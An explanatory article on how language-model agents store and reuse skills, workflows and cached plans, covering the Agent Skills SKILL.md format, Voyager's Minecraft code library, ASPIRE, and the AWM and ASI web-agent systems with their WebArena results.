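# Skill Libraries and Plan Caching in Language-Model Agents

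## What does a language-model agent store when it stores a skill or a plan?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, operates other software to do tasks such as writing and testing code, filling in web forms and searching documents. By default, an agent starts each task with only its instructions and what the model learned in training. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and still treats the next one as new. Researchers and companies have tried to solve this problem by having agents save what worked and retrieve it for later tasks. A *skill* is a named, reusable procedure stored outside the model as code, text or both, and a *skill library* is the collection from which an agent retrieves skills. Some systems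 store plans or recordings of past runs instead.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model reads an observation (a request, a web page, the output of a program), chooses an action, and reads the result as its next observation. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says this loop separates an agent from a chatbot that answers once. Before acting, the model often writes out its reasoning about the next step, called a *reasoning trace*. Many designs split the work between a planner model, which decides what to do, and an actor model, which does it and reports back. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) reports that planning accounts for most of the computing cost.

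Suppose a user asks for the cheapest direct flight from Edinburgh to Lisbon on 14 May. The agent opens an airline's site, closes a cookie notice and finds the search form. It types the date and gets an error, because the site takes dates only from a pop-up calendar, so it uses the calendar instead. The results mix direct and connecting flights, so it looks for a filter, sorts by price and picks a flight. It then enters the passenger's details, declines insurance and a hire car, and stops at the payment page for the user's approval. Nearly every step requires a call to the model.

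Someone who booked on the same site last week would skip much of this, because they already know about the calendar, the filter, the two offers to decline and the order of the pages. They still have to look at today's prices, check that the cheapest flight has a seat left, and notice if the airline has moved the filter. They also have to consider the traveller's plans, which may include a wedding at noon that makes a flight landing at 11.40 too late.

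*Deliberation* means working out what to do at the time of acting, by generating and weighing steps for the present case. A *stored reaction* is behaviour fixed earlier that a matching situation triggers with little or no new reasoning. Most of what agents store falls somewhere between the two. An agent that reads the stored note "use the calendar, not the text box" and then finds its own way through a booking site still does most of the deliberation. If it instead repeats last week's clicks, it does almost none, and it loses the chance to reconsider if the date it picked is now full. The idea is older than language models. AI researchers built planners that adapted old plans decades ago, and Jiang and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist John Anderson's ACT-R theory, in which an expert's advantage lies mostly in a large stock of condition–action rules that fire automatically and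 leave attention free for harder problems.

### Weights, cached answers and cached computation

A skill is a separate file that a person can read, edit or delete without changing the model. What the model knows about airline websites in general is stored in its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. No one can look up the line about pop-up calendars in the weights, and changing them requires more training. Huang and colleagues make the same distinction between internal memory, which is in the weights and the model's running state, and external memory, such as text records and searchable databases.

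A stored plan records how to get to an answer, which can be reused even when the answer itself changes. Some chatbot services instead store pairs of questions and answers and return the old answer when a sufficiently similar question arrives, a technique known as semantic caching. This works for a question about the capital of Portugal, but it fails for a flight search, because last week's "£84, leaving at 07.10" is probably wrong today. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise the key statistics of a dataset. Different users can word the request identically, but the right answer depends on the dataset they supply.

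Prompt caching, or KV caching, works at a lower level than plan caching. As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate numbers ("keys" and "values") for each piece of text. The software that runs the model can keep these numbers and skip the computation when a later prompt repeats the same text exactly. This makes the model cheaper to run but doesn't change its choices, so an agent with a cached prompt still has to discover the pop-up calendar. The stored numbers also work only with the model that produced them, whereas a different model can read a stored plan. An operator can use prompt caching and a plan store together.

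Jiang and colleagues go further and define a skill formally, as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R):

- C, the applicability condition, maps the current observation and goal to 0 or 1. For the flight skill it would give 1 when the goal is to book a flight and the airline's site is open.
- π, the policy, maps the observation and the history of the run to the next action, or to another skill.
- T, the termination condition, determines from the observation, history and goal whether the skill has finished, successfully or not.
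- R, the interface, lists a name, the parameters to fill in (origin, destination, date) and what the skill returns.

Without C, nothing in the skill determines when to use it, and without T, whatever called it cannot tell when to resume. Under this definition, a single web-search call is a tool and not a skill, because it contains no decisions or sequence of steps. An ordinary plan is not a skill either, because it usually disappears when the session ends. The definition is broader than the everyday use of the word in that π may be a trained controller, in which case the skill would be stored in a set of weights.

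### Four forms of stored item

The simplest thing to store is text. A travel clerk, or a model reviewing its own successful bookings, writes a note: choose the date from the calendar, tick "direct only", sort by price, decline the extras. A note drawn from past runs, with a slot for the destination in place of "Lisbon", is called a *workflow*. The agent finds the note by comparing the new request with the note's title or description, then adds the text to the model's prompt. The model still chooses every click, so it can depart from the note where the page has changed, but it can also misread or ignore the note.

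Stored code lets an agent carry out part of a task without calling the model at each step. A programmer or a model writes a function that takes an origin, a destination and a date, operates the calendar, and returns the direct flights sorted by price. The agent may see the function in a list of available tools or find it through a search. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent from 2023, keeps programs it wrote itself in a database and searches them by meaning. When the model calls the flight function, the function makes a dozen clicks with no model calls between them. If the airline redesigns its form, the function may stop with an error, or it may press the wrong button and continue.

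A plan template keeps a plan's strategy without its particulars. In the system of Zhang and colleagues, software writes the template after a successful run. Fixed rules remove long-winded reasoning from the log, and then a small language model removes names and numbers. For the flight, the template might read "search direct flights from [origin] to [destination], compare prices, book the cheapest". The system files the template under a keyword. When a later request has the same keyword (a *cache hit*), some deliberation is still needed, but a small, cheap planner model, weaker than the large planner, fits the template to the new case before the actor model carries it out. When no template matches (a *cache miss*), the request goes to the large planner.

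A recorded run preserves the most detail. A recorder logs each click and keystroke while a person or an agent books a flight, and *replay* software later performs the same sequence with a new date and passenger name. The user may pick the recording by name, or the software may match the new request against the one that produced the recording. In pure replay, a model takes part only if a step fails. This detail makes the recording fragile, because a click at a fixed point on the screen hits the right button only if the window size and scroll position are the same as before. A full log can also serve as a worked example for a model that writes its own plan. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving complete old logs to the small planner in this way, and it still wrote a new plan each time.

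### Retrieval by embedding and by keyword

An agent needs to find the right stored procedure for each request, because using the wrong one can do harm. It usually searches with *embeddings*. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space, and places texts with similar meanings close together. The software computes an embedding once for every stored item and again for each new request, then returns the items nearest to the request or all those within a set distance.

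Similarity in meaning doesn't always show whether two requests need the same plan, though. "Book Ms Okafor on the morning flight from Edinburgh to Lisbon" and "Cancel Ms Okafor's booking on the morning flight from Edinburgh to Lisbon" share almost every detail but need different plans. "Get me to Oslo by air on Friday" looks quite different from the booking request but needs the same plan. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they compared whole requests. Names of people and companies influenced the comparison too much, and a threshold loose enough to catch the real matches also let in false ones.

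They instead have a small model reduce each request to a keyword for its general intent, so a request to average all the numbers in a document becomes "mean calculation". The system then looks for a stored plan with exactly that keyword. In their comparison, this produced fewer false hits and fewer missed matches than whole-request similarity at the thresholds they tried. However, a request reduced to "book flight" would miss a plan filed under "flight booking". They accepted that risk because allowing near-matches between keywords would have brought back the threshold problem.

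If a library is small enough, the software doesn't need to search it. It can list every item in the prompt, with a line or two about each, and let the model choose.

### The SKILL.md folder

Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format on 16 October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. A skill in this format is a folder that contains at least a file called SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the file to open with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Instructions follow in ordinary text, with no prescribed structure. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. A skill for booking flights might contain general instructions, a script that operates the calendar, and a separate file on group bookings.

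The agent loads all this in stages. At start-up the prompt receives only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens apiece (a token is a word or part of one). When a request seems to fit a skill, the model opens the whole of its SKILL.md, which authors should keep under 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files only when it needs them. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF documents keeps the instructions for filling in forms in a separate file and includes a Python script that lists a document's form fields. The agent can run that script without reading either the script or the PDF into its prompt. Loading in stages saves a great deal of text, but two hundred installed skills would still take up some 20,000 tokens before the user had asked for anything. It also means that the model may run code it has never read, and Anthropic advises users to review the files of any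 skill from a less trusted source before using it.

The format is looser than the formal definition above. The description stands in for C, but it is prose that the model has to interpret, and no required field corresponds to T. On the Agent Skills website, the project's maintainers promise "consistent, auditable procedures". Consistency is a fair claim for the scripts, which run the same way on the same input, but less so for the instructions, because the model reads them afresh each time and decides how to act on them.

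People write most of these folders by hand, though Anthropic suggested from the start that users ask Claude to write up its own successes and mistakes as skills. Alzubi and colleagues automated the work with a system in which one agent attempts a set of questions, another studies the failures alongside the correct answers and proposes a skill, and another writes the folder. An *admission check* then decides whether the new version enters the library. It joins a shortlist if there is room or if it outscores the weakest member on questions set aside for the purpose. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the model, accuracy on questions about US Treasury documents rose from 60.6% to 67.9%. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because they ran each configuration once and the admission check used 17 questions. In a companion experiment on web search, one of the skills was an instruction to deliberate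 more, by trying other readings of the question and checking several sources before answering.

Other companies took up the format quickly. Anthropic published it as an open standard on 18 December 2025. Willison (2025) noted within a day that the project's website already listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code as adopters, but not OpenAI. By 20 December, OpenAI had added skills to the documentation of its Codex coding agent. By April 2026, Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* listed 33 products, including Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral's Vibe. In August, people from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel released a wrapper that bundles skills with connections to outside tools (Kirschner, 2026, *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*).

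On 22 October 2026 Anthropic handed the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had founded with Block and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms, including ChatGPT, support the standard, with 1 million skills published and nearly 280 million installations. *Agent Skills*, by the foundation's vice-president, Jones, traces the 1 million figure to a single public registry, skills.sh. These figures come from the standard's promoters, and an installation doesn't show that an agent ever opened the skill. The figures also reveal little about use inside companies. Engineers at Block, for instance, share an internal marketplace of hundreds of skills for work such as code review and incident response, and run them with whichever agent they prefer.

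## How does Voyager write, test and reuse its own code?

Voyager, a Minecraft agent, writes its skills as JavaScript programs. Wang, Xie and colleagues presented it in *VOYAGER* in May 2023. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that program robots, traces the skill library in that field back to Voyager.

Minecraft has no set goal. Players collect materials and combine them into tools, and each grade of tool lets them mine the next material. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone one can mine iron, and an iron one can mine diamond.

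### From a proposed task to a stored program

Voyager first prompts GPT-4 to propose a task, a step that Wang and colleagues call the automatic curriculum. The prompt lists the agent's inventory, health and position, the blocks and creatures nearby, and the tasks the agent has completed or failed so far. It instructs GPT-4 to choose a new task that is not too hard, with the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible. GPT-4 responds with a short phrase in a fixed format, such as "Craft 1 stone shovel".

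The software then looks for stored programs that might help. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a general suggestion for how to do the task. The software combines this suggestion with the latest messages from the game, converts the result into an embedding and fetches the five closest programs. GPT-4 receives their code in its prompt, along with basic functions written by the researchers, such as `mineBlock`, `craftItem` and `killMob`. It then writes a plan, followed by a new program.

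A stone shovel takes one piece of cobblestone and two sticks, which are made from planks, which are made from logs. In the example from Wang and colleagues, the game's feedback showed that the agent was two sticks short of a shovel and two planks short of making the sticks. GPT-4's program first mines cobblestone if the agent has too little. If the agent has fewer than two sticks, the program counts the planks, and if there are fewer than two planks, it mines an acacia log and makes planks from it. It then makes the sticks and finally the shovel, calling a basic function for each step.

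Messages like these are one of three kinds of feedback that GPT-4 gets after a program runs. The second is the error text from the JavaScript interpreter. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", the error showed that the game has no such item, so GPT-4 changed the program to make a wooden axe. The third comes from a second GPT-4 instance, the critic, which receives the task and the agent's state after the run. The critic judges whether the task succeeded and, if it failed, suggests how to complete it.

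GPT-4 gets at most four rounds per task, and the software searches the library again in each round, using the new feedback. If the critic never approves the result, the task goes on the failed list and the curriculum may propose it again later. If the critic approves, GPT-3.5 describes the program in up to six sentences, and the software stores the program with the embedding of that description as its key. Wang and colleagues tested retrieval on 309 samples and found that the right skill came first 80.2% of the time and was among the top five 96.5% of the time.

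Stored programs can call one another. For example, `mineCobblestone`, which Wang and colleagues print, checks whether the agent has a wooden pickaxe and calls `craftWoodenPickaxe` if it doesn't. It then explores until it finds stone and mines eight blocks. A later shovel program could do all of this with a single call to `mineCobblestone`.

### Deliberation stops when the program starts

In Voyager, GPT-4 writes a new program for each task, even when the library already holds one for nearly the same job. It reads the five retrieved skills and decides which to use in the new program. *Muscle Memory for Agents* (2026) points out that, in skill libraries generally, the model still has to select, combine and invoke the skills, even though they may run in an outside interpreter.

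Voyager makes no model calls while the program runs, though, just as with the flight-booking function. The exploring function moves the agent in one direction for up to a minute and checks a stopping condition every second. If a zombie attacks, the agent keeps walking unless the code has a branch for zombies. This did little harm in the experiments because the software revived a dead agent nearby with its inventory intact, whereas a player who dies in an ordinary game drops everything.

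No model monitors the program as it runs, so the program has to check its own preconditions. Voyager prompts GPT-4 to write functions that check for the items they need and collect any that are missing, because the functions will be reused. Not all the printed skills do this. The one for catching fish makes a fishing rod if the agent has none, but the one for filling a bucket with water never checks for a bucket.

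A third program, `craftWoodenPlanks`, does check the inventory for a log, but it mishandles the case where there is none. It records which kind of log it finds. If it finds none, it mines one but doesn't update the record, so the next line tries to craft planks of no specified kind, which would stop the program with an error. The agent was probably carrying a log when the critic approved the program. Voyager requires only one success in one situation before it adds a program to the library, so any branch that didn't run is untested.

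### What the library adds

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 prompting iterations, each a single round of writing code. Wang and colleagues report that it found 3.3 times as many items as the agents they compared it with, and reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster. These figures measure the whole system. The other agents (ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT) were general designs for text tasks that Wang and colleagues adapted to Minecraft, and none had a curriculum or a skill library.

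Comparing Voyager with and without its library is a better guide to the library's contribution. The table gives the average number of iterations to reach each goal, the spread between runs and the number of successes. Each cell covers only three runs.

| Goal | With library | Without library |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 7 ± 2 (3 of 3) |
| Stone tool | 11 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 9 ± 4 (3 of 3) |
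| Iron tool | 21 ± 7 (3 of 3) | 29 ± 11 (3 of 3) |
| Diamond tool | 102 (1 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 19 ± 3 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) |
| New world: golden sword | 18 ± 7 (3 of 3) | 30 ± 9 (3 of 3) |
| New world: lava bucket | 21 ± 5 (3 of 3) | 27 ± 9 (3 of 3) |
| New world: compass | 18 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 26 ± 3 (3 of 3) |

In the first four rows, the agent builds its library as it goes, and the evidence that the library helps is weak. It makes no clear difference to wooden or stone tools. The gap is larger for iron tools, but with only three runs per condition and so much variation between them, chance could easily explain it. The diamond result depends on a single run.

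The new-world test is more convincing. Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a fresh world and gave it four tasks it had not seen, with a limit of 50 iterations. The agent was faster on all four tasks when it had the full library from its earlier runs. But Voyager still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without the library, against 12 of 12 with it, so the library mostly saved rounds of programming and rarely made the difference between success and failure. It helped AutoGPT more, which went from 0 successes in 12 to 4 when Wang and colleagues gave it Voyager's skills. These tests can't show whether the gain came from running old code or from having good examples in the prompt, because switching off the library removes both.

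Other parts of Voyager seem to matter at least as much as the skill library. The number of items discovered fell by 93% when Wang and colleagues replaced the curriculum with randomly chosen tasks, and by 73% when they removed the critic. They give no percentage for removing the library and report only that the agent without it tended to level off in the later stages.

Without the critic, the agent spent all four rounds on every task, even when the first program had worked, so it had fewer rounds left for finding anything new. Wang and colleagues describe the critic mainly as the means of deciding when to move on. Li and colleagues take the 73% drop as a sign that the admission check shapes what an agent learns to reuse. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of having fewer rounds.

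The critic also made mistakes, sometimes failing to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider. Such an error wastes rounds and may make Voyager discard a good program. Approving a bad program would be worse for the library, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often either error happened. The critic's prompt allows false approvals because the critic judges by the final state. It counts a full hunger bar as proof that the agent has eaten, so a program that did nothing could pass if the agent's hunger bar was already full.

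### A convenient version of Minecraft

Voyager controls its character through Mineflayer, a JavaScript interface, instead of pressing keys. One Mineflayer call can find a block up to 32 blocks away, walk to it and dig it up. Voyager reads its surroundings as text, such as a list of the names of nearby blocks, and doesn't see the screen. Wang and colleagues therefore left agents that work from screen pixels out of their comparison, and said they were interested in GPT-4's capacity to keep learning rather than in perception or motor control.

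The lack of vision also limited which skills the agent could learn. The critic can't use an inventory to check whether a wall is straight, so the curriculum's instructions rule out building, placing, planting and trading. Voyager did build a house and a Nether portal (a doorway to another part of the game), but people judged the results by eye or broke the job into steps. *VoyagerVision* (2025) added visual input to Voyager's design.

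GPT-4 had also learned a good deal about Minecraft in training. *Lomekwi* (2026), which studies how agents discover tools, uses the example of obtaining rotten flesh. A new player has to meet a zombie, find out that zombies drop rotten flesh, and kill one. GPT-4 already knew that zombies drop it. Its knowledge was patchy, though. It proposed crafting copper swords, which don't exist in the game, and tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. These results don't show how well the same loop would work in a setting the model has never read about.

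### What later systems changed

Some of Voyager's successors rely more on stored skills and less on new planning. Odyssey, another Minecraft agent, starts with 223 skills that its developers wrote or adapted from Voyager, so its model mostly chooses among them. Li and colleagues report that ViReSkill, a robot system from 2025, stores a whole successful program for each task and replays it without calling a model, planning again only if the replay fails.

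Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026), in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, first reran Voyager's published code in Minecraft with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. Over six runs, Voyager took 34 ± 10 iterations to reach iron tools and reached diamond twice. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model, it reached diamond in one of six runs. Including the original three runs, Voyager reached diamond in 4 of 15, so its difficulty was not limited to the 2023 version of GPT-4.

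Their own system treats the library as code that needs maintenance. Each skill has explicit preconditions, which must be true before it runs, and postconditions, which should be true afterwards. The software plans backwards from the goal, choosing skills whose postconditions meet the remaining requirements, and requests a new plan from the model only when no stored skill fits. When a program fails, a model traces the fault through the skills the program called and edits the ones responsible. For instance, if crafting a stone pickaxe fails for lack of cobblestone, the model may add a loop to `mineCobblestone` that continues until there is enough. Voyager's published algorithm adds skills but has no step for repairing them.

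Constant editing could break skills that already work, so Shi and colleagues make a repair less likely as a skill proves itself:

P(update) = 0.9 × σ(5 × (0.6 − V)) + 0.1

V is the skill's success rate minus a penalty for having few runs, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When a repair is due, a skill with V = 0 has about a 96% chance of an update, and one with V = 1 has about a 21% chance. The software also merges near-duplicates. For example, it combines separate skills for mining oak and birch logs into one that takes the type of wood as a parameter. It undoes a merge if the success rate on three recent tasks involving the affected skills drops by more than 20%.

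With GPT-5-mini, this system reached diamond tools in all six runs, after an average of 35 ± 16 iterations. A version without the repair step did about as well up to iron but did not reach diamond in any of its three runs. The competing system reached diamond in two of six runs with the same model. The samples are still small, and Shi and colleagues were testing their own design, but the difference between six successes and the competitor's two is better evidence than anything in the 2023 ablation.

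They also retested each agent on tasks it had already mastered, and found that Voyager's success rate on these fell quickly as it learned new ones. This is evidence against Wang and colleagues' claim that a skill library reduces forgetting because stored code doesn't fade. The most likely explanation is that Voyager keeps the code but has to find it again and write a new program around it each time, which gets harder as the library fills with near-duplicates. Reorganising the library afterwards helped only to a limited extent. Shi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reorganise a finished Voyager library of 58 skills, and the result solved 69% of a set of combined tasks, compared with 85% for the library that their system had maintained throughout.

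Four of Voyager's authors later worked on *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot system with a different kind of library. The library stores advice about repairs, in text with an occasional code sketch, and a model writes the robot's program anew for each task. In one case, a simulated robot could see a radio on a table but couldn't reach it, because every position it tried to drive to was too close to the table's edge. The system added a lesson to the library to try approaching from other angles when the route planner keeps failing near an obstacle. Each entry records the symptom, when the advice applies and what to do. *ASPIRE* also checks new skills more strictly than Voyager does, by requiring a fresh agent to attempt the original task with the proposed skill and reproduce the success.

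Lu and colleagues then gave three hand-picked lessons from simulation to an agent programming a real two-armed robot with different controls. With the lessons, the robot lifted a drinks can in 19 of 20 attempts, up from 13, and opened and pushed a drawer in 11 of 20, up from 0. It put a bowl on a plate every time with or without the lessons, but the agent used fewer tokens with them.

On ten long simulated tasks the agent had never practised, average success rose from about 5% with an empty library to about 31% with lessons from 90 earlier tasks. But Li and colleagues point to one task, turning on a stove and placing a moka pot, where success fell from 68% to 26% as the library grew from 50 source tasks to 90. Lu and colleagues check each entry once, when it enters the library, and acknowledge that some may later become stale or misleading.

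## Should a learned web workflow be advice in the prompt or an action the agent can call?

*ASPIRE* stores written advice and Voyager stores programs, but their tasks are too different for a comparison of their results to help much in judging which form is better. Researchers have compared the two forms more directly on websites, using the same tasks and the same model. Most of these tests use WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working imitations of an online shop, the shop's back office, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a map site. A program checks whether the agent completed each task, and the agent doesn't see the result.

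### Advice in the prompt

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, keep workflows as text. (Zora Zhiruo Wang led this work, while Guanzhi Wang led the work on Voyager.) In their system, AWM, a language model L takes the user's instruction q, a text memory M and the current observation o, and returns an action a. At the start, M only describes basic actions such as clicking and typing. After each task, a language model reads the run and judges whether it succeeded. If the verdict is yes, a model extracts a set of workflows, W, and the software adds them to the memory. The agent then chooses its actions by

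L(q, M + W, o) → a

The plus sign just means that the software appends the text. The list of actions the agent can take stays the same.

The extraction prompt requires routines that recur across tasks, have at least two steps, and use variable names in place of specific values. From an order for dry cat food, the model should keep the product search and replace "dry cat food" with "{product-name}". In a workflow for entering flight details, the agent types the city and then clicks "{best-popup-option}", which it has to choose by looking at the pop-up list.

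AWM can also build new workflows from earlier ones. On the map site, the agent learned a routine called "find a place by its name" from its first few tasks. When a later task required a place's zip code, the agent followed the stored steps to find the place and worked out the rest. AWM saved the whole sequence as "get the zip code of a place". A text workflow like this has to include the earlier steps again, whereas a Voyager program would call the older skill.

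AWM keeps a separate memory for each site. On WebArena, these memories held an average of 7.4 workflows each, few enough to put them all in the prompt.

### Results on WebArena

With GPT-4, AWM completed 35.5% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues compared it with BrowserGym, which had scored 23.5% and which they considered the best published agent that worked without human-written guidance. But BrowserGym also received each page's raw code, while AWM saw only the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements. When they ran BrowserGym with that outline alone, it scored 15.0%. This is the fairer comparison, especially since Steel.dev, which sells browser tools for agents and ranks WebArena results, attributes the 23.5% to GPT-4o instead of GPT-4. AWM also needed fewer steps per task, 5.9 against 7.9. It also scored slightly higher than SteP (33.0%), an agent with 14 workflows that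 human experts had written for WebArena.

Part of this gain comes from WebArena's design. Many of its tasks come from shared templates, so one good workflow can solve many near-identical tasks. Wang and colleagues checked for this by keeping only one task from each template. AWM then scored 33.2% against BrowserGym's 20.5%, so its lead shrank from 20.5 points to 12.7, which is still a large gain for tasks that don't share a template.

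It's less clear that extracting workflows carefully matters. Wang and colleagues also tried using fixed rules to choose what to store. The rules kept one run for each distinct sequence of action types, deleted invalid clicks, and saved the rest of the run with its specific details. This version scored 35.6%, about the same as the 35.5% for workflows extracted by a model, although it took slightly more steps (6.3 against 5.9). But the rules used WebArena's own task templates to remove duplicates, an advantage an agent wouldn't have in ordinary use.

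Extraction did better on Mind2Web, a second benchmark, which compares each step the agent proposes with the step in a recorded solution. The step success rate was 45.1% with extracted workflows and 43.4% with the rule-based ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that complete examples bias an agent towards the page elements that appeared in them.

"Agent Workflow Memory" (AWM) found little difference between writing the advice as code and writing it as prose. AWM normally writes actions in a code-like form, such as a click command with an element's number. When a model turned these into plain sentences ("click the submit button"), the step success rate on Mind2Web barely changed, at 45.4%. So the choice between text and code matters mainly if the agent can run the code.

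### The same workflows as callable actions

Wang and colleagues also tested workflows as actions the agent can call, by wrapping each workflow in a function. A login workflow, for example, became a single action that clicks the username box, types the name, clicks the password box, types the password and presses the submit button.

On Mind2Web, agents called these functions in only 18.5% of tasks. Wang and colleagues report that 91% of test tasks on the same benchmark used the text workflows, though following advice is a looser standard than calling a function. They took the low call rate as a sign that current agents resist using newly added actions. A simpler possible explanation is that the workflows were still in the prompt as text, so an agent could follow the routine without calling a function.

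Adding callable actions to the text workflows raised the step success rate from 45.1% to 46.4%. The effect on whole tasks is uncertain, partly because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues write that both versions had an overall success rate of 3.2%, but their table gives 4.8% for text alone and 3.6% with callable actions added. With so few successes in either condition, a drop of 1.2 points is weak evidence that the actions did harm. Wang and colleagues did find that callable actions can fail because a fixed sequence can't respond to changes such as a list of airports that pops up halfway through a flight booking.

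### Agent Skill Induction tests a skill before storing it

In April 2025, some of the same researchers returned to callable skills with a stricter design. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent Skill Induction (ASI), which also learns from its own runs as tasks arrive, but saves Python functions and adds them to the agent's list of actions.

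In one example, from the shop's back office, the agent clicked "Marketing" and then "All Reviews", searched the reviews for the word "satisfied", and sent the user the answer, 2. After a model judges such a run successful, the software deletes any steps that caused errors and shortens the reasoning trace from about 88 tokens per step to 13. A model then writes functions of two to five steps each. From this run, it wrote `open_marketing_reviews()`, which makes the two clicks, and `search_reviews()`, which takes a search term and the identifiers of the search box and button.

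The same model then rewrites the old run to call the new functions wherever they apply. An agent that retried the task instead might solve it without the functions, leaving them untested.

The rewritten run has a flaw, however. It still ends by sending the user "2", so it would produce the right answer even if both functions were broken. ASI therefore cuts every ordinary action that comes after the last function call. The browser executes what is left, and the agent has to finish the task from there, in this case by reading the number from the page. The functions enter the library only if the new run passes three checks:

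- A language model judges that the run solved the task.
- The run calls at least one of the new functions.
- Every call to a new function changes the page.

If the run passes, the library gains only those functions that it called.

This is a better admission check than Voyager's, because the stored function has to work when the agent runs it a second time, and an auditor could repeat the test. It still covers only one task on one site, and a function can change the page in the wrong way and pass the last check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted, wrote the functions and judged the results in the experiment, so a misunderstanding in one role could easily recur in another. Repeating the task could also be a problem outside a benchmark. Searching the reviews twice is harmless, but testing a skill for placing orders might place a second order.

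Wang and colleagues tested ASI, AWM and the same agent without learning on WebArena, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ASI completed 40.4% of tasks, AWM 36.3%, and the agent without learning 32.7%. ASI also used the fewest steps, averaging 5.0 per task, compared with 5.9 for AWM and 5.6 without learning.

AWM therefore beat an agent with no memory by 3.6 points with Claude, compared with 20.5 points with GPT-4 in the earlier paper. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the gain was most likely smaller because Claude could already do much of what GPT-4 had needed the workflows to do. Without learned workflows, Claude scored close to what GPT-4 had scored with them.

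We can also roughly estimate from the step counts how often agents called the stored functions. One call replaces two to five steps, so it saves one to four. If nothing else about the runs changed, an average saving of 0.6 steps would mean that agents averaged less than one call per task. ASI's agents probably still did most of their work through individual actions such as clicks.

### How much of the gain comes from testing?

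Unlike AWM, ASI tests its skills and makes them callable. To separate the effects of these two differences, Wang and colleagues took skills that had passed the test and, in some versions, put them in the prompt as AWM does. They ran this comparison only on the shopping site.

| What the agent stored | How the agent could use it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untested text | Advice in the prompt | 32.6% |
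| Tested programs | Advice in the prompt | 36.4% |
| Tested programs, rewritten as text | Advice in the prompt | 39.0% |
| Tested programs | Callable actions | 40.1% |

When skills were given as text, testing them first raised the success rate by 6.4 points. Making the tested skills callable added only another 1.1 points. WebArena spreads its 812 tasks over five sites, so 1.1 points on one site is probably about two tasks. On this evidence, most of ASI's advantage in success rate comes from storing better skills, and an agent can get nearly all of it by reading those skills in its prompt.

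The 32.6% for untested text may be wrong, because it is exactly what the agent with no learning scored on this site in the main experiment, where AWM scored 34.8%. If 34.8% is the right starting point, tested text gained 4.2 points instead of 6.4, which is still much more than 1.1. Wang and colleagues also describe the step from untested text to tested programs as a gain of 4.2 points, though their table gives 3.8.

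The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of testing, because the tested text began as short functions, and writing a function may itself produce a cleaner routine. AWM's text workflows on the shopping site were often muddled. One combined searching for a product with adding it to a wish list, and another was about gaming accessories although its steps would have suited any product. ASI's equivalent was a compact `search_product()` function. The comparison didn't include a version with untested but callable programs, which would have helped settle the question.

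ASI was more selective than AWM. It added skills to its library in 15.6% of turns, compared with 31.4% for AWM, even though the two had similar numbers of successful runs to learn from (58 for ASI and 70 for AWM).

The 36.4% for tested programs in the prompt arose because agents saw what looked like a usable function and tried to call it, but the software offered no such action. This is almost the opposite of the reluctance that the 18.5% call rate had suggested. Whether an agent calls a stored function seems to depend a good deal on the model and on how the software presents the function.

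### Longer tasks and real websites

Callable skills have a clearer advantage on long, repetitive jobs. Wang and colleagues wrote a set of such jobs, such as putting five different products in a basket, and scored each by the share of its parts that the agent completed. Averaged over the five sites, ASI scored about 80%, AWM 59% and the agent without learning 41%. One task was to change a customer's billing and shipping addresses after a house move. The agent without learning visited irrelevant pages until it reached the 50-step limit. AWM's agent succeeded in 27 steps. ASI's agent took 4, because it had one function for opening the address settings and another for filling in an address.

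ASI's lead over AWM on these tasks was statistically significant for both success and number of steps. The tasks favour ASI because they ask an agent to do the same thing five times, so it can reuse a function that does it once. However, plenty of office work is repetitive in the same way.

Wang and colleagues then tested skills from three of WebArena's simulated sites on their real counterparts, using ten information requests per real site. The table gives the success rate and average number of steps.

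| Real website | No learning | AWM | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (shopping) | 80.0%, 5.4 steps | 80.0%, 5.0 steps | 90.0%, 3.4 steps |
| Reddit | 40.0%, 4.8 steps | 56.7%, 4.8 steps | 76.7%, 4.4 steps |
| Google Maps | 63.3%, 7.4 steps | 100.0%, 6.2 steps | 93.3%, 4.4 steps |

The function for searching a shop worked on Target without changes, but the function for sorting products failed because it chose from a drop-down menu and Target opens a sidebar. Agents usually noticed the mismatch and rarely tried to call functions that no longer worked. When Wang and colleagues let both systems keep learning on the new sites, AWM's success rate on Reddit rose from 56.7% to 63.3%. ASI's success rates stayed the same, but it saved slightly more steps.

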